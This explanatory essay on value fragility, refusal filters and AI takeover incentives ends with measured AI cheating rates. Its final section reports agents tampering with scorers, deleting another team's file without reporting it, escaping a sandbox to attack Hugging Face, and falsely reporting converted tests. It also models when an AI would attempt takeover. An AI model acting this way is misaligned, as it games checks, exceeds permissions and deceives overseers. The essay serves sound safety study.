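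Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful strategy that its refusals don't cover. The acceptable failure rate then depends on the number of options again. If the system searches a million harmful plans in each of the 1,000 cases, it needs only one unblocked plan per case to cause harm, and the limit on the failure rate per plan is again one in ten billion. Refusals therefore tolerate more error only if the system isn't searching for ways around them.

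A system also has to refuse the first time it gets a real opportunity to do harm. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to ensure when the system's motives are unlike a human's, because people find it harder to predict how such motives will apply in a new case. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power. If developers have to rely on this with early systems, Carlsmith wants them to switch to a different approach quickly.

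## Whether real AI systems meet the conditions for large regret

Whether a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous in practice depends on what the error is, which options the AI system can reach, and how hard the system searches them. People who argue about whether human value is fragile often make different assumptions about these facts without stating them.

### What "fragile" requires

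Yudkowsky's 2009 essay gives examples besides boredom of values whose loss would ruin the future. Without contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that simulate pleasant experiences. Without consciousness, a civilization might flourish with nobody to experience it. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such loss would be this bad, but not that every loss would be. His claim requires some attributes of value to be essential, as all of them were in the logarithmic example.

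Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that even if a 1,000-byte specification captured worthwhile happiness exactly, small mutations in it would quickly reduce the value of the future that an AI created from it. This is true only if the AI optimizes hard enough to exploit the errors the mutations introduce.

Carlsmith's 2024 definition calls value fragile if slightly different values, under extreme optimization, lead to outcomes that differ in important ways. The usual argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions can agree well on familiar options but be uncorrelated over the far larger set that a powerful optimizer searches. The option with the highest possible Û would then have the same expected true utility as a random option. Anyone who thinks a random arrangement of matter would be worthless should therefore expect the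 optimizer's choice to be worthless too.

The earlier results on large action spaces show that the correlation between an agent's utility function and true utility breaks down when independent errors have much heavier tails than true utility, but not when their tails are normal-like. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why this happens.

Carlsmith also describes values that aren't fragile. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist loses nothing in a world run by a paperclip maximizer, although the maximizer would rank a world with only one paperclip very low. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of them suffer. The second example works only if most of the outcomes an AI might push the world toward don't involve suffering.

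Another exception is an agent that cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards. This is like the earlier budget examples with the roles reversed. If an agent gives people's utility a weight of 1 percent and both utilities are logarithmic, people get 1 percent of everything, which could be plenty. If the agent's own goal is linear instead, people get only 1/99 of a unit. Carlsmith likewise expects a little concern to help most when resources have diminishing value.

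Extremal Goodhart, as usually stated, also applies to differences between humans. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of the map. If the argument always held, two people with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each find the other's ideal future worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people with the power to shape the future would create one far better than a world of paperclips. If he's right, some differences in values don't make the outcome worthless even under strong optimization, and it would be useful to know whether the differences between people and AI systems are of that kind.

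### Approximation and generalization

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that failures of this kind come from poor generalization, not from approximation. He relies on the 2δ bound, which implies that if optimizing Û leads to large regret, Û must have been far off for some option. Wentworth finds that real failures fit this pattern: the approximation works in one region but fails far outside it.

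On this view, a utility function can be slightly wrong everywhere and still be safe. But a learned utility function may still be unsafe, because it can be slightly wrong on familiar cases and very wrong on others. Wentworth accepts most of Carlsmith's conclusions about the role of fragility in AI risk, but thinks the argument changes the case for concern about other people's values. An agent that cares about those values has to work out what they imply in situations unlike any people have faced, and its answer may differ from theirs. In the hardest cases, there may be no clear fact about what people's values imply.

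Yudkowsky now describes the problem in a similar way. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the 2025 book with Soares relies little on the old fragility thesis because current methods are too poor to produce even a near miss, such as an AI that values love, fun and novelty but not music. He expects training to get some parts of the utility function roughly right on the training data, but he expects the options that maximize those parts elsewhere to be far from what developers hoped for.

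Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, is more optimistic about learned values. People who write down human values tend to leave out something essential, like someone who describes a face and forgets the nostrils. A machine learning system also learns faces imperfectly, but most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. Grace expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

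How far Grace's comparison goes depends on how the agent uses what it has learned. Producing a typical face requires no search for extremes. When researchers instead search for the image that makes a network respond most strongly, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. Carlsmith draws the same contrast between asking a current image model for the most catlike image possible, which gives quite reasonable results, and searching for the input that a classifier scores highest. Carlsmith leans toward the second as the better test, though without much confidence. The comparison is therefore most reassuring for agents that stay close to their base distribution.

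Grace also assumes that AI systems won't take over the world suddenly. If people can keep modifying and replacing the systems, the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than they gain influence. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure restrain many of them. Grace thinks imperfectly aligned AI might be no worse. But correction requires people to notice problems in time, and Neth doubted they could when the missing attributes are hard to measure. A system that learned to hide its aims would also escape correction during training, so its aims could be far from human values instead of slightly off.

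### Which change, and what happens next

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that people on both sides of this debate leave their claims incomplete. Fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so anyone who says value is fragile has to specify what changes and how that change affects the outcome. Changing an agent's training data is different from changing a perfect maximizer's utility function, and giving the same flawed function to a quantilizer is different again. Even if two people agree about what humans value, one who imagines a maximizer quickly gaining power may call value fragile, while one who imagines many partly aligned systems under human supervision may not.

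Turner also reads Yudkowsky's original claim more narrowly than many people do. On his reading, the claim is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something that has reliably inherited human values shapes it. Humanity itself could do this, using AI systems that let people stay in control. The claim alone doesn't imply that developers will build a maximizer or that alignment will be difficult.

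Wentworth would rather first ask which states the agent can reach, given how the world works, and then ask which errors in Û lead to a bad choice among those states. Wentworth's sketch of an answer uses the curvature of the true utility U near its peak. Suppose U = 1 − 50x² − 0.005y². An error that moves the agent's choice from the peak by 0.1 along x lowers U by 0.5, while the same shift along y lowers it by 0.00005. If the agent can change only y, even a fairly large error is harmless. Wentworth warns that the sketch has many problems, including that it describes only small shifts around the best state.

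Turner also objects that an agent need not search for whatever its own evaluator scores highest. A person who cares about a friend thinks of a few ways to help and picks one, rather than searching every possible act for the one most likely to fool their own judgment.

The coverage factor shows how much a limited search could help. Suppose an agent's evaluator wildly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that searches every plan will find it. An agent that thinks of ten typical plans and picks the one its evaluator rates highest will choose the overrated plan about once in 100,000 decisions, so over that many decisions it has about a 63 percent chance of choosing it at least once. Considering only ten plans gives less protection if training has made the agent likely to think of plans that its evaluator overrates.

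### Refusing and maximizing

Carlsmith's case for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power rests on a similar distinction. In his example, an AI system learns a concept called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the system looked for the most schmonest action possible, it might well find one where the two concepts differ. But if it only rejects actions that aren't schmonest enough and uses other criteria to choose among the rest, the difference matters only when a dishonest action passes the filter.

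Carlsmith compares this filter to an image classifier, which can recognize new photographs reliably even though specially designed images fool it. Carlsmith adds that an odd concept of honesty may lead a system to act oddly without trying to take over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous because power helps with almost any of them. This kind of filter still fails if the system searches hard for harmful actions that pass it, as in the last section's example of a million plans per case.

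Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to search that hard. According to their book, an AI system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can satisfy, so the whole mixture can't be satisfied either. In the terms used here, this preference is a wrong utility W with a small share and no upper limit. The contamination bound allows enormous regret in this case, which supports part of their argument.

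Carlsmith replies that a small desire for more resources still has to outweigh the system's reluctance to seize power and its fear of failing. Developers can also restrict the system's options, which limits what it could gain. On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligent system would have so many ways to take over that it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

How much a system wants to take over also depends on how much it values a future run by humans. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and a human-run future at s. An expected-utility maximizer tries to take over only if its chance of success exceeds s. For s = 0.99 that chance has to exceed 99 percent, but for s = 0.1 only 10 percent. Carlsmith points out that fragile values make s low, because the future people would create looks almost worthless to a system with slightly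 different values. If success is certain, the system tries to take over even at s = 0.99, so the argument that it would do so doesn't require fragile values.

Coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky has long defended, give another reason to expect maximization. An agent without consistent preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, and a capable agent would avoid such losses. Carlsmith doubts that this forces AI systems to maximize one utility function over time. A person who refuses to lie now, even if this will lead to five lies later, can have consistent preferences at each moment. The losses from inconsistency may also be too small to matter.

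Carlsmith takes a commercial argument more seriously. Customers will want AI systems that pursue goals such as making money over several years. A system that pursues such a goal hard has a reason to get around any restriction that interferes with it. Carlsmith considers this a real difficulty but notes that meeting this demand doesn't require goals for the whole future of the universe, and that many useful jobs, such as watching other systems for suspicious behavior, need no long-term goal.

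The two sides also disagree about how much future situations will differ from training. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment". Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid some of this difference by increasing a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it extensively before giving it any. Neither prediction follows from the bounds on regret.

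### How narrow the target is

*No Easy Eutopia* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a future nearly as good as the best possible one is a narrow target, and that a society could look wonderful by ordinary standards and still miss most of the achievable value through a single moral mistake. This could happen, for example, if the value of the future is roughly the product of several independent factors.

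Suppose the value of the future depends on ten factors, and each reaches 90 percent of its best possible level. The future is then 90 percent as good as it could be if value is the average of the factors, but only 35 percent as good if value is their product. If nine factors are perfect and the last reaches 10 percent, the average is 91 percent and the product is 10 percent.

This argument is a reason to expect large regret, but not necessarily a catastrophe. A future that achieves 35 percent of the best possible value could still be far better than the present. Grace similarly suggests that imperfectly aligned AI might produce what people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, but not the best one they could have designed. Humans who keep control of the future could also miss a narrow target by making the same moral mistakes.

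### What cheating rates reveal

Developers can measure some of these conditions in today's systems. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Gemini figure and gives details of the test.

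Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Like the railway agent, it chose an option that looked good by a simple measure but was bad for the people concerned. Current agents can therefore make this kind of error.

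The rates don't measure regret, because they count how often a model cheats, not how much harm it does. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and does 100 units of harm each time does more harm on average than one that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs and does 1 unit each time.

Average cheating rates also don't show that a model maximizes anything. An agent that always maximized a fixed score would cheat in every scenario where cheating scored higher and in no others. An average rate of 50 percent could come from such an agent, if cheating scored higher in half the scenarios, or from an agent that cheats half the time in every scenario.

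If the models behave like Boltzmann optimizers instead, the odds of cheating are the base odds times e^(kΔ), where k is the optimizing power and Δ is the extra score for cheating. The odds are about 1 to 124 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.7 to 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of a factor of about 209. A difference in the base odds, k or Δ could explain this, and we can't tell which from the cheating rates alone.

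Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work.

| Experiment | First situation | Cheating rate | Second situation | Cheating rate |
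|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis | No instruction against cheating | 33.0% | Strictest instruction | 8.5% |
| Vaid, networks of 256 agents | No neighbor cheated | 2% | A neighbor cheated | 44% |
| Vaid, new task | Agent had seen no earlier work | 32% | Agent had seen an accepted cheat | 70% |

A fixed utility function could explain some of these changes. The strictest instruction warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, which lowers the expected score from cheating. But four models cheated more under instructions not to. Vaid's results are also hard to explain as agents maximizing their chance of acceptance. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, which imitation explains better.

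Some cheating may come from mistaken beliefs instead of wrong goals. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for four of these models, ranging from 9.1 to 14.1 percent over 475 runs each.

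Britain's safety institute concluded that training methods substantially affect cheating and that raw capability isn't the only cause, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability by itself makes systems exploit every flaw in a score, but it provides little evidence about systems much more capable than those tested.

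An incident in July 2026 gives stronger evidence of hard search. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The scorer had flaws, many agents searched for them, and the agents could reach options that the designers had meant to rule out. The incident shows that these conditions can occur together in current systems, but not how often they do.

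Rates of misbehavior in ordinary use are lower than the highest rates in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2 percent of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

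None of these studies is large enough to show that failures are as rare as long deployments with irreversible decisions would require. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. By the rule given earlier, confirming a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without a failure. To test whether regret grows as the theory predicts, researchers would also have to give the same agent more options or attempts and measure the true result each time, as the best-of-N experiments did with math answers.
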